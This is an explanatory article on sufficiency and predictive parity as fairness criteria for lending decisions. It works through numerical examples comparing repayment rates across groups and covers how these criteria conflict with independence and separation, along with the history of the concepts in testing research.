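# Sufficiency in lending decisions: comparing repayment rates among accepted applicants of each group

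## Loan decisions, scores and repayment in two groups

Sufficiency is a statistical criterion for checking whether a decision rule treats groups of people alike. A lender's rule satisfies it when accepted applicants of every group repay at the same rate and rejected applicants of every group would have repaid at the same rate. The law usually protects the groups being compared. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other things. Comparing repayment rates seems a natural way to check whether a lender has complied, though how much it can prove depends on how lenders choose their borrowers and what they record afterwards.

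### From application to decision

Fifty years ago most people applied for a loan in person at a bank, and a loan officer decided whether to lend and at what price. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies an online platform where software makes both decisions and no employee intervenes. Lending decisions now usually rely on a credit score computed from the applicant's information.

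The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) explains how lenders build a credit-scoring model. It is a chapter of the credit-card manual that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank regulator, wrote for its examiners in 2007. The modeller starts with a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applications that the bank rejected. For the rejected applications, the modeller has to guess how the loan would have gone. The modeller then uses statistical analysis to find the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad ones, commonly the person's payment record, present debts, years of using credit, and time at the current address or with the current employer. Each answer earns points, and their sum is the score. Before the bank relies on the model, someone who had no part in its design tests it, often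 on accounts that the modeller set aside for this.

A score of this kind mainly ranks applicants by risk. To find the default rate for a given score, the bank has to check how often past borrowers with that score failed to pay, which the FDIC calls calibration. This rate varies from bank to bank, even for the same score from the same credit bureau (a company that collects records of people's debts and payments), because banks attract different customers.

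Research on fair lending mostly uses "score" to mean an estimated probability of repayment, between 0 and 1, rather than a number of points. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, write it as s(X) = P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with characteristics X repays. If the estimate is right, about 85 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.85 will repay, but the score doesn't show which ones.

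The lender then needs a cut-off, the lowest score at which it accepts an applicant. According to the FDIC, management weighs the estimated revenue from a few more approvals against the estimated number of additional bad accounts, and often considers marketing and customer service costs too. A bank that wants to grow can lower its cut-off and tolerate more defaults. Some banks use different cut-offs for different populations, and some have an employee review applicants in a middle band of scores.

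The score and the decision are separate. In *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making*, Hertweck and Heitz (2021) describe a model that predicts whether the applicant will repay and a decision rule that combines the prediction with business matters such as current interest rates. Two lenders can therefore give the same applicant the same score and reach different decisions. The decision is D, with D = 1 for an accepted applicant and D = 0 for a rejected one. Under a cut-off t, D = 1 whenever the score is at least t.

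The applicant's group is A. US law requires scoring models to exclude race, ethnicity, national origin and sex, and to a limited extent age, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Lenders generally may not ask for this information except on mortgage applications, which makes it hard to compare groups. The Federal Reserve therefore matched the credit records of 301,536 people to demographic information held by the Social Security Administration. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited had no such records and had to estimate each applicant's likely race and gender using names.

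Leaving A out of the model does not make the groups' scores alike. In the Federal Reserve's data, Black and Hispanic people had lower scores on average than non-Hispanic white and Asian people, and people under 30 had lower scores than older people. A lender that uses a single cut-off will therefore accept a smaller share of some groups than of others.

### What counts as repayment

The outcome Y is 1 if the borrower repays the loan and 0 if the borrower defaults. For a rejected applicant, Y is what would have happened if the lender had made the loan, which it never sees.

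Even when a lender has made a loan, someone has to decide what counts as a default. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, warns that default has no clear definition, since defaults differ in how much of the debt the lender recovers and how long that takes. The common convention in US consumer credit is to count a payment 90 days late within two years. Equifax, one of the three big credit bureaus, describes the FICO score it sells as an indicator of how likely a consumer is to become more than 90 days delinquent in the next 24 months. FICO builds that score by examining credit behaviour at two dates 24 months apart, according to its *Research into Scoring More Consumers, Part 2*.

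Conventional credit scores predict whether a borrower will fall at least 90 days behind on *any* debt in the next eight quarters (Albanesi and Vamossy 2024, *Credit Scores*). A borrower who pays every instalment on a car loan but falls three months behind on a credit card has defaulted by this measure. Someone who pays two months late and then catches up has not, nor has a borrower who keeps up for two years and stops paying in the third. In Albanesi and Vamossy's credit bureau data, 18.4% of consumers met the definition. The Federal Reserve's measure, which *Classification* quotes, also counts a new collection agency account or an adverse public record. Individual banks have their own definitions, which the FDIC says differ especially between banks that lend to low-risk customers and those that lend to high-risk ones. An account that a bank classes as "bad" for scoring need not be one it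 has written off.

If one group's borrowers tend to default early and another's tend to default late, counting defaults over two years will make the second group look better than counting them over five years would. Two studies that track the same borrowers over different periods can therefore report different gaps in repayment and both be correct.

Lenders often express repayment as odds, the number of good accounts for each bad one. The ABA Banking Journal (2018) compares an older and a newer score for the same people in an example with a cut-off of 670. Those whose score rose above 670 had repayment odds of 15.5 to 1 over the next 24 months, so about 94% of them avoided a 90-day delinquency. For those whose score fell below 670, the odds were 5.7 to 1, so about 85% avoided one. The score separated better risks from worse ones, but a lender using that cut-off would have turned away many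 people who kept up their payments.

A yes-or-no outcome also leaves out the amounts lent and repaid, and when the repayments were made. A borrower who stops paying after the first instalment costs the lender far more than one who stops after the thirtieth, but Y is 0 for both. For 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, Coots and colleagues had the amount lent and every monthly repayment, so they could calculate the annual return on each group's loans. Most of the theory uses the yes-or-no simplification, which is tolerable for explaining how the fairness criteria work, but a lender's profit can't be calculated from its repayment rate alone.

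### Three comparisons between groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for comparing how a rule treats groups, and *Classification* reduces them to essentially three. Hertweck and Heitz show that these criteria differ in which people they compare.

- **Acceptance rates.** Of all the applicants in each group, what share gets a loan? Equality here is independence.
- **Error rates.** Of the applicants who would repay, what share does the lender reject, and of those who would default, what share does it accept? Equality of both rates is separation.
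- **Outcomes given the decision.** Of the applicants the lender accepts, what share repays, and of those it rejects, what share would have repaid? Equality of both shares is sufficiency.

The last two comparisons both use the lender's decision about each person and whether that person would repay a loan. Error rates measure how often the lender rejects people who would repay and accepts people who would default. Sufficiency instead compares repayment rates among people who received the same decision.

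The base rate is the share of all applicants in a group who would repay, P(Y = 1 | A). Hertweck and Heitz stress that it describes the population, not the decision rule. A lender can still influence it indirectly, because it covers only the people in the group who apply. Advertising in one neighbourhood and not in another, for instance, can change who applies.

### An example with 2,000 applicants

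Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply to the same lender for the same loan. Each applicant has one of five probabilities of repaying, and the lender knows each applicant's probability exactly. The numbers below are fictitious.

| Probability of repaying | Applicants in group 1 | Applicants in group 2 | Lender's expected gain per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 200 | 0.40 |
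| 0.75 | 160 | 240 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 260 | −0.60 |
| 0.40 | 40 | 200 | −1.40 |
| **All applicants** | **1,000** | **1,000** | |

Both groups contain people at every level of repayment probability, and an applicant with a probability of 0.85 is equally likely to repay in either group. The groups differ only in how many members they have at each level. Most of group 1 is at the top, while nearly half of group 2 is at the two lowest levels.

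Multiplying each repayment probability by the number of applicants who have it, then adding the results, gives the number expected to repay if everyone received a loan. For group 1 that is 380 + 255 + 120 + 60 + 16 = 831, a base rate of 83.1%. For group 2 it is 95 + 170 + 180 + 156 + 80 = 681, a base rate of 68.1%.

The last column of the table is based on the assumption that the lender gains 1 on a loan that is repaid and loses 3 on a default. The loss is larger because the lender may lose part of the sum it lent, whereas repayment earns it only the interest. The expected gain on an applicant who repays with probability p is p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3. This is zero at p = 0.75, positive above and negative below, so the lender's break-even cut-off is 0.75, or odds of 3 to 1.

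In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) give a general rule for the cut-off. It is the extra cost of accepting someone who defaults, compared with rejecting that person, divided by the sum of that cost and the extra cost of rejecting someone who would have repaid. Here that is 3 / (3 + 1). Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so a lender that gains 100 on a repaid loan and loses 300 on a default has the same cut-off. *Classification* assumes for illustration that a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns. That ratio would raise the cut-off here to 6/7, about 0.857, and only the applicants at 0.95 would be worth accepting, which is 400 people in group 1 and 100 in group 2.

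The profit on each group depends only on the cut-off for that group, so Valdrighi and colleagues can solve for each group separately. They get the same break-even probability for both, whatever the groups' base rates. A lender interested only in profit therefore has no reason to require a higher probability of repayment from one group than from the other, provided that its gains and losses per loan are the same in each.

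With a cut-off of 0.75, the lender accepts 400 + 300 + 160 = 860 applicants from group 1 and 100 + 200 + 240 = 540 from group 2. It expects to gain 440 on group 1 and 160 on group 2. If it lent to everyone, it would expect to gain 324 on group 1 and lose 276 on group 2, because so many of group 2's applicants are at levels where it expects a loss.

The lender expects neither gain nor loss on applicants at exactly 0.75. Accepting them follows the FDIC's definition, under which a bank extends credit at or above the cut-off score. Kozodoi and colleagues accept only scores above the cut-off. Under that rule, the lender would accept 700 and 300 applicants from the two groups, with the same expected profit.

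Real lenders have less precise information than the lender in this example, and more options. Albanesi and Vamossy compared a widely used credit score with a machine-learning model of default and concluded that the score put 41% of consumers in a risk category that did not match their actual probability of defaulting. Lenders can also charge riskier applicants more instead of rejecting them. The platform in Coots and colleagues' audit sets a higher target return for riskier loans, so it might offer an expensive loan to an applicant at 0.60, whom the lender in the example would reject. The example uses a fixed price and exact probabilities, so the difference between the acceptance rates of 86% and 54% comes entirely from the mix of applicants in each group.

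## What it means for a decision to satisfy sufficiency

Written as an equation, sufficiency requires the following for each decision d:

E[Y | D = d, A = a] = E[Y | D = d, A = b], for all groups a and b.

The left-hand side is the average of Y among members of group a who received decision d, which for a yes-or-no outcome is their repayment rate. A lender that can only accept or reject has two values of d to check, so the definition comes to two equations:

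- **Accepted half:** P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) is the same for every group a.
- **Rejected half:** P(Y = 1 | D = 0, A = a) is the same for every group a.

Lending decisions satisfy sufficiency when the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false omission rate (FOR) are each equal across groups. PPV is the repayment rate among accepted applicants, and FOR is the share of rejected applicants who would have repaid. *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, 2023) uses this definition and reserves "predictive parity" for equal PPV alone. Other authors replace FOR with the share of rejected applicants who would have defaulted, which is equivalent because that share is 1 − FOR.

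Suppose a lender sorts 1,000 applicants from each of two groups as follows. The numbers are made up and unrelated to those in the earlier example.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, repay | 720 | 405 |
| Accepted, default | 80 | 45 |
| Rejected, would have repaid | 100 | 275 |
| Rejected, would have defaulted | 100 | 275 |
| **Base rate** | **82%** | **68%** |

In both groups, 90% of accepted applicants repay (720 of 800 in group 1 and 405 of 450 in group 2), and 50% of rejected applicants would have repaid (100 of 200 and 275 of 550), so the lender's decisions satisfy sufficiency. If only 220 of the 550 people rejected in group 2 would have repaid, the false omission rates would be 50% in group 1 and 40% in group 2, and the decisions would satisfy predictive parity but not sufficiency.

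The criterion is called sufficiency because the decision is enough for predicting the outcome. Someone who knows that this lender accepted an applicant should put the chance of repayment at 90%, and learning the applicant's group should not change that estimate. Formally, the outcome Y and the group A are independent given the decision D, written Y ⊥ A | D.

Sufficiency does not guarantee that a lender lends to people who are likely to repay. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that the labels of the two decisions are arbitrary. If the lender in the table accepted everyone it now rejects and rejected everyone it now accepts, it would still satisfy both equations, even though half of its borrowers in each group would default. A lender that accepts everyone usually fails sufficiency, because its repayment rate in each group is that group's base rate,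 and the base rates would have to be equal.

### Money outcomes and price tiers

The definition also works when Y is an amount of money. If Y is the annual return on a loan, sufficiency requires that loans with the same decision earn the same average return in every group.

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general form, comparing E(U | J = j, A = a) across groups. U is the benefit or harm to the person, and J is the feature that determines which people have an equal claim to the benefit. Setting J to the decision gives a comparison of the same kind as sufficiency. But U here measures what the borrower gains, which can fall as the lender's return rises, as when the interest rate is higher.

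Equal repayment rates do not ensure equal returns. Suppose 90% of accepted applicants repay in each group and the lender gains 1 on each repaid loan. If group 1's defaulters stop paying early and cost the lender 3 each, its average gain per loan is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If group 2's defaulters stop late and cost 1 each, the average gain is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Equal averages also guarantee less when the outcome is an amount of money than when it is yes or no. Every loan to one group might return 5%, while half the loans to the other return 15% and half lose 5%. The averages match, but lending to the second group is riskier. Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, use a stricter definition, which requires P(y | a, r) = P(y | r) for every outcome y, group a and prediction r, so the whole distribution of returns has to match.

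Decisions can also have more than two values. A lender might reject some applicants and offer the rest a loan at 9%, 16% or 24% interest. It then has four equations to satisfy, one for rejection and one for each interest rate. Even if it satisfies all four, the overall repayment rate among borrowers may differ between groups, because one group may have a larger share of its borrowers in the expensive tiers. An auditor therefore has to specify whether "the decision" means the approval or the interest rate.

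Price tiers raise another difficulty because the interest rate can affect whether a borrower repays. A borrower who could manage the instalments at 9% may default at 24%. *Classification* assumes that acting on a prediction does not change the outcome, so for a tiered decision, Y has to mean repayment at the price the lender actually charged.

### A decision as a score with two values

A score S is calibrated by group if P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s for every score value s and every group a. This means that people with the same score repay at the same rate in every group, and that this rate equals the score. Sufficiency of a score requires only that the groups' rates match.

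A decision is a score with two values, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. For that score to be calibrated, every accepted applicant would have to repay and every rejected applicant would have to default if given a loan, which no lender can achieve. But if we replace "accept" with 0.9 and "reject" with 0.5, the repayment rates in the table above, the score is calibrated in both groups. In this sense, sufficiency is calibration within each decision.

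*Classification* proves that such a relabelling exists for any score that satisfies sufficiency:

1. For each score value s, let ℓ(s) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a). By sufficiency this number is the same whichever group a we use, so one function ℓ serves all groups.
2. Replace every score s with ℓ(s).
3. Consider the members of group a whose new score is v. Their old scores may differ, but ℓ(s) = v for each of those old scores. Within group a, the people at each old score repay at rate v, so all of them together repay at rate v too:

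P(Y = 1 | ℓ(S) = v, A = a) = Σ P(S = s | ℓ(S) = v, A = a) × ℓ(s) = v,

where the sum runs over the old scores s with ℓ(s) = v. The weights in the sum may differ between groups, but this has no effect because each weight multiplies the same number v. The new score is therefore calibrated by group. The converse is immediate: if the repayment rate at score s is s in every group, it is the same in every group.

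If people with the same number of credit score points repay at the same rate in every group, the lender can convert the points into probabilities that are calibrated within each group. A decision based on a calibrated score may not satisfy sufficiency, however, because a cut-off reduces many score values to two outcomes, accept or reject.

### Conflict with independence and separation

The definition of separation is the definition of sufficiency with Y and D swapped. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, call the two criteria converses of each other. The lender in the table satisfies sufficiency but fails both other criteria by a wide margin.

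| Criterion | Rate that must be equal | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Acceptance rate, all applicants | 80% | 45% |
| Separation | Acceptance rate, those who would repay | 87.8% | 59.6% |
| Separation | Acceptance rate, those who would default | 44.4% | 14.1% |
| Sufficiency | Repayment rate, accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Sufficiency | Repayment rate, rejected | 50% | 50% |

**Independence.** A group's base rate p is the average of its two repayment rates, weighted by how many people the lender accepts and rejects. With μ for the acceptance rate, Benger and Ligett (2026) write this as

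p = μ × PPV + (1 − μ) × FOR.

Suppose two groups have the same repayment rate among accepted applicants (PPV), the same repayment rate among rejected applicants (FOR), and the same acceptance rate (μ). Their overall repayment rates (p) must then be the same, because p = μ · PPV + (1 − μ) · FOR. Sufficiency requires equal PPV and FOR, and independence requires equal μ, so a lender cannot satisfy both unless the groups' overall repayment rates are equal.

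Solving for the acceptance rate gives μ = (p − FOR) / (PPV − FOR). For group 1 this is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.80, and for group 2 it is (0.68 − 0.50) / 0.40 = 0.45. The acceptance rates differ by 35 percentage points, although the base rates differ by only 14. If a lender satisfies sufficiency and accepts the better risks, its acceptance rates always differ by at least as much as the base rates do, because PPV − FOR cannot exceed 1.

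**Separation.** Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of applicants who would repay that the lender accepts. Let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of applicants who would default that it accepts. Out of all applicants in a group, a fraction TPR × p receive a loan and repay it, and a fraction FPR × (1 − p) receive a loan and default. The repayment rate among the accepted is therefore

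PPV = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

The conflict is easier to see in odds. Dividing the fraction who repay by the fraction who default gives

PPV / (1 − PPV) = (TPR / FPR) × p / (1 − p).

Separation makes TPR / FPR the same in both groups. So if one group's applicants have higher odds of repayment than the other's, its accepted applicants also have higher odds, by the same factor. If the lender applied group 1's error rates to group 2, the repayment rate among group 2's accepted applicants would fall from 90% to 80.8%, and the share of its rejected applicants who would have repaid would fall from 50% to 31.8%.

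Equal base rates remove the conflict. So does FPR = 0, in part: if the lender never accepts anyone who defaults, every accepted applicant repays and PPV is 100% in each group, whatever p is. However, this rescues only the accepted half. The lender may still reject people who would have repaid, and they make up a larger share of the rejected applicants in the group with the higher base rate. For both halves of sufficiency to hold along with separation when base rates differ, the lender must make no errors at all. (Being wrong about every applicant would also work, as it is perfect prediction with the labels swapped.)

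The conflict arises only when both error rates must be equal across groups. PPV and TPR can both be equal if FPR can differ. In the example, the lender could accept 87.8% of those who would repay in each group and keep PPV at 90% if it accepted only 20.7% of those who would default in group 2, compared with 44.4% in group 1. To do this, it would need to screen group 2 more accurately than group 1, which may not be possible with its data.

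Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the conflict while studying COMPAS, a score for the risk that a criminal defendant will reoffend. The journalists of ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at the same rate. Using data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Chouldechova found that both were right for cut-offs of 4 or more on the ten-point scale. She rearranged the formula above into

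FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR.

In her data, the share who reoffended, p, was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so the odds p / (1 − p) were 1.04 and 0.64. If PPV is equal for both groups, FPR divided by TPR must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, regardless of how the score is designed.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without any cut-off. They combined calibration by group with two other conditions: the people who would repay must have the same average score in each group, and so must the people who would default. A short calculation shows why these clash. Let m₁ be the average score of those who would repay and m₀ the average score of those who would default. In a calibrated group the average score of all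 applicants equals the base rate, so p = m₁p + m₀(1 − p), which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = m₀ / (1 − m₁).

If m₀ and m₁ are the same in both groups, the base rates must be the same too, unless m₀ = 0 and m₁ = 1, which is perfect prediction. With the relabelled decisions from the table, the average scores of those who would repay are 0.85 in group 1 and 0.74 in group 2. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if all three conditions nearly hold, either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

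*Classification* notes that the conflict arises only when separation and sufficiency apply to the same decision. A lender's score can satisfy sufficiency while the decisions based on it satisfy separation. *Mapping the Tradeoffs* also finds the criteria compatible in some uncommon cases with more than two outcomes. Suppose borrowers pay on time, pay late or default, and the share of non-defaulters who pay late is the same in both groups. A lender that recognises every future defaulter but cannot tell late payers from punctual ones satisfies both criteria, even if one group has more defaulters. This is because the lender's only errors are between late and punctual payers, and the ratio of late to punctual payers is the same in both groups.

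### Names for the criterion

Researchers use several names for the two halves, and "predictive parity" has more than one meaning.

| Name | Accepted half | Rejected half |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Yes | Yes |
| Conditional use accuracy equality | Yes | Yes |
| Overall predictive parity | Yes | Yes |
| Positive predictive parity | Yes | No |
| Negative predictive parity | No | Yes |
| Predictive parity | Yes | Some authors only |

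Papers differ on whether "predictive parity" requires only equal positive predictive value (PPV) or also an equal false omission rate (FOR). Berk and colleagues introduced "conditional use accuracy equality" in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) and noted that Chouldechova's version covers only one of the two outcome classes. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) also reserves "predictive parity" for equal PPV, and attributes the term "overall predictive parity" to the legal scholar Sandra Mayson. *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (2023) instead requires predictive parity for every value of the decision, and Benger and Ligett (2026) require it for both PPV and FOR. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) avoids the ambiguity by naming the two conditions separately, as positive and negative predictive parity.

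Even the one-sided meaning depends on which decision an author codes as 1. In Chouldechova's paper, Y = 1 means that a defendant reoffends, and the equation covers defendants rated high risk. The lending equivalent of a high-risk rating is a rejection, so applying her formula unchanged to default risk would mean comparing default rates among rejected applicants, which a lender cannot observe. *Classification* warns that this reversal of "positive" and "negative" often causes confusion in default prediction.

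The meaning of "calibration" also varies. Chouldechova calls a score well calibrated if people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group. She doesn't require that rate to equal the score, so her definition is the same as sufficiency of the score. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), the first version of her paper, she called this property "test fairness" and wrote that it carries over to the decision after a cut-off. In the 2017 version, she corrects that claim and warns that a well-calibrated score can fail predictive parity.

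### Origins in educational and employment testing

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 led American researchers to ask whether college admission and employment tests were fair to Black applicants. Cleary (1966), in *Test Bias*, called a test biased against or in favour of a group if its predictions for that group are consistently too low or too high. She compared SAT scores with grades at three integrated colleges and found little evidence of such bias, although Hutchinson and Mitchell note that in larger, later studies the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades. Her criterion resembles sufficiency of a score, but differs mainly in that it concerns predictions from a straight line fitted to the data, whereas sufficiency compares the groups' outcomes at every score.

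The origin of predictive parity is less clear. *Classification* credits Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass with considering equal PPV in the rule for employers they proposed in 1971. Hutchinson and Mitchell disagree. They read Einhorn and Bass as comparing only the chance of success *at* the cut-off. Cole's *Bias in Selection*, written soon afterwards, supports their reading. Cole explains the rule with an employer who will hire anyone with at least a 70% chance of doing the job well. For each group, the employer finds the test score at which the chance is 70% and hires everyone above it. This equalises the chance of success of the lowest-scoring person hired from each group, but not the average success of all those hired.

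Hutchinson and Mitchell trace equal PPV to a 1973 paper by Robert Linn, who described the criterion without recommending it. Linn cited Einhorn and Bass for it, apparently by mistake, which may explain why later authors credit them with it. Also in 1973, Cole proposed that applicants who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group, which is half of separation. In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick set out both halves of sufficiency and both halves of separation but endorsed neither pair. Work on such definitions then largely stopped, and many of the criteria that machine-learning researchers proposed decades later are identical to these earlier ones.

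The distinction between the last person accepted and the average person accepted applies to lending. The lender in the earlier example with 2,000 applicants used a cut-off of 0.75 for both groups, so it followed Einhorn and Bass's rule. Whether it also satisfied Linn's criterion depends on how far above 0.75 its other accepted applicants were.

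## Why a score calibrated by group gives unequal repayment rates after a cut-off

The lender in the example with 2,000 applicants knows each applicant's exact probability of repaying, so its score is perfectly calibrated in both groups. It also uses the same cut-off, 0.75, for everyone, but accepted applicants in the two groups still repay at different rates.

| Score | Group 1: accepted | Group 1: expected to repay | Group 2: accepted | Group 2: expected to repay |
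|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 380 | 100 | 95 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 255 | 200 | 170 |
| 0.75 | 160 | 120 | 240 | 180 |
| **Total** | **860** | **755** | **540** | **445** |

The repayment rate is 755/860 = 87.8% in group 1 and 445/540 = 82.4% in group 2, a gap of 5.4 percentage points. The two groups repay at the same rate within each row of the table, so the gap comes from their different mixes of scores. In group 1, 47% of borrowers have the top score and 19% are exactly at the cut-off, while in group 2 the figures are 19% and 44%.

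Sufficiency also fails among rejected applicants. Of the 140 people the lender rejects in group 1, 76 (54.3%) would have repaid. Of the 460 it rejects in group 2, 236 (51.3%) would have repaid.

### The average score above the cut-off

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions*, prove the general rule behind this result. If a score is calibrated by group, and the decision depends only on the score and perhaps the group, then the repayment rate among a group's accepted applicants equals their average score:

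P(Y = 1 | D = 1, A = a) = E[S | D = 1, A = a].

The lender used only score and group to decide whom to accept, so it cannot have picked out the better or worse risks among members of group a with score s. Those it accepted with that score therefore repay at rate s. Averaging over all the scores in the accepted group gives the equation. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes the repayment rate in terms of a graph of the group's score distribution, as the mean of the part to the right of the cut-off.

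The rule can fail if people override the score. If an employee reviews the applicants who score 0.75 and is good at spotting the better risks, more than 75% of those the employee accepts will repay, even though 75% of all applicants with that score would repay.

Canetti and colleagues also show that group 1's accepted applicants repay at a higher rate than group 2's if, for every score above the cut-off, a larger share of group 1's accepted applicants have at least that score. The example meets this condition, since 47% of group 1's accepted applicants score 0.95, against 19% of group 2's, and 81% score at least 0.85, against 56%.

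A group's base rate doesn't determine the repayment rate among its accepted applicants. A third group with 500 applicants scored at 0.95 and 500 at 0.40 would have a base rate of 67.5%, slightly below group 2's, but its accepted applicants would repay at 95%.

Moving the cut-off changes the size of the gap:

| Lowest score accepted | Accepted, group 1 | Accepted, group 2 | Rejected, group 1 | Rejected, group 2 |
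|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 75.2% | 65.1% |
| 0.85 | 90.7% | 88.3% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| 0.75 | 87.8% | 82.4% | 54.3% | 51.3% |
| 0.60 | 84.9% | 75.1% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.40 (everyone) | 83.1% | 68.1% | – | – |

Calibration by group guarantees equal repayment rates among accepted applicants only if the lender accepts just those with the top score, and among rejected applicants only if it rejects just those with the bottom score. No single cut-off satisfies both conditions. Canetti and colleagues prove that accepting only the top score always equalises repayment rates among accepted applicants when the same scores occur in every group. They also construct a calibrated score for which no other common cut-off does so.

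The spread of scores depends on the lender's data as well as on the applicants. Suppose the lender cannot tell group 2's applicants at 0.75 from those at 0.60. These 500 people have a combined repayment rate of (180 + 156)/500 = 67.2%, so a calibrated score gives all of them 0.672 and the lender rejects them. It now accepts only 300 people from group 2, who repay at 88.3%, slightly more than group 1's 87.8%. The gap has changed sign, although the applicants and the cut-off are the same and the score is still calibrated in both groups. The lender's expected profit is also the same, because it expected to gain nothing from the applicants at 0.75. But 240 more people are refused a loan, and three-quarters of them would have repaid it.

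### Separating the mix of scores from repayment at each score

If a score is not perfectly calibrated, a gap in repayment rates can have two sources. Let wₐ(s) be the share of group a's accepted applicants who have score s, and let rₐ(s) be the rate at which they repay. The group's overall repayment rate is the sum of wₐ(s) × rₐ(s) over all accepted scores. The difference between groups 1 and 2 is then exactly

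Σ [w₁(s) − w₂(s)] × [r₁(s) + r₂(s)]/2 + Σ [r₁(s) − r₂(s)] × [w₁(s) + w₂(s)]/2.

The left sum is the mix part, which comes from differences in how many borrowers each group has at each score. The right sum is the rate part, which comes from differences between the groups' repayment rates at the same score. Multiplying out the brackets shows that the two parts add up to the whole gap.

With a score calibrated by group, r₁(s) and r₂(s) both equal s, so every term in the rate part is zero. The mix part in the example is

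0.280 × 0.95 − 0.022 × 0.85 − 0.258 × 0.75 = 0.054,

which is the full 5.4 points.

This kind of split is standard in demography and economics. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender differences in the UK, credits Kitagawa with dividing a gap between two groups into a part due to composition and a part due to rates, and Oaxaca and Blinder with extending the idea to regression. The two methods are often called by the same name, but *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) points out that they overlap only in special circumstances.

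The formula above averages the two groups' rates and mixes. An analyst could instead weight the difference in mix by group 1's repayment rates alone, or by group 2's. This choice has no effect when both groups have the same repayment rate at each score, but it can have a large effect when they don't.

### Equal repayment rates from a miscalibrated score

Suppose the lender's score is too low for some of group 2. Of the 240 applicants with a score of 0.75, 209 would repay (87.1%) rather than the 180 the score predicts. Group 2's accepted applicants now repay at a rate of 474/540 = 87.8%, the same as group 1's to one decimal place. The decisions satisfy predictive parity almost exactly, but among people with a score of 0.75, group 2's repayment rate is 12 percentage points higher than group 1's.

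The mix part still favours group 1 by 3.8 points, and the rate part cancels it. Each part is 5.4 points if we use group 1's repayment rates as the reference, and a little over 2 if we use group 2's. According to *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), the choice of reference group can even reverse the conclusion of this kind of decomposition.

An error like this can lead a lender to refuse people loans. If the score also understates the chance of repayment for group 2's applicants at 0.60, and 78% of them would repay, the lender is turning away 260 people whose loans it would expect to be profitable. Comparing repayment rates among accepted applicants would not reveal this.

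The equality also depends on the cut-off. If the lender raised it to 0.85, group 1's borrowers would repay at 90.7% and group 2's at 88.3%. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) has a similar hiring example with an uncalibrated score. At a cut-off of 0.6, the success rate is 60% among both the men and the women selected. At 0.75, it is 100% for men and about two-thirds for women.

### When calibration and predictive parity agree

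If the score is calibrated by group, accepted applicants in both groups repay at the same rate whenever their average scores are equal. This happens most simply when both groups have the same share of their accepted applicants at each score, even if the numbers accepted differ. If group 2 had 200 applicants at 0.95, 150 at 0.85 and 80 at 0.75, half of group 1's number at each score, its borrowers would also repay at 87.8%. For rejected applicants in both groups to be equally likely to repay, the groups also need the same average score below the cut-off.

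Even with a score calibrated by group, accepting the same share of each group does not guarantee equal repayment rates among those accepted. *Fairness Metrics* describes a lender that accepts 60 of 100 applicants from each of two groups. Accepted applicants have one of two score levels, and in both groups 75% of those at the higher level repay, compared with 50% at the lower level. One group has 40 borrowers at the higher level and 20 at the lower, so 40 of its 60 borrowers repay. The other has 20 at the higher level and 40 at the lower, so only 35 of its 60 repay.

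Different spreads can also have the same average by chance. A group whose borrowers all score 0.85 will repay at the same rate as one with half at 0.75 and half at 0.95. But the averages can be equal at every cut-off only if the two groups' scores have the same distribution, and therefore the same base rate. When a lender lowers its cut-off from the highest score to the next one, the averages stay equal only if the ratio of applicants at those two scores is the same in both groups. The same argument applies at each lower score.

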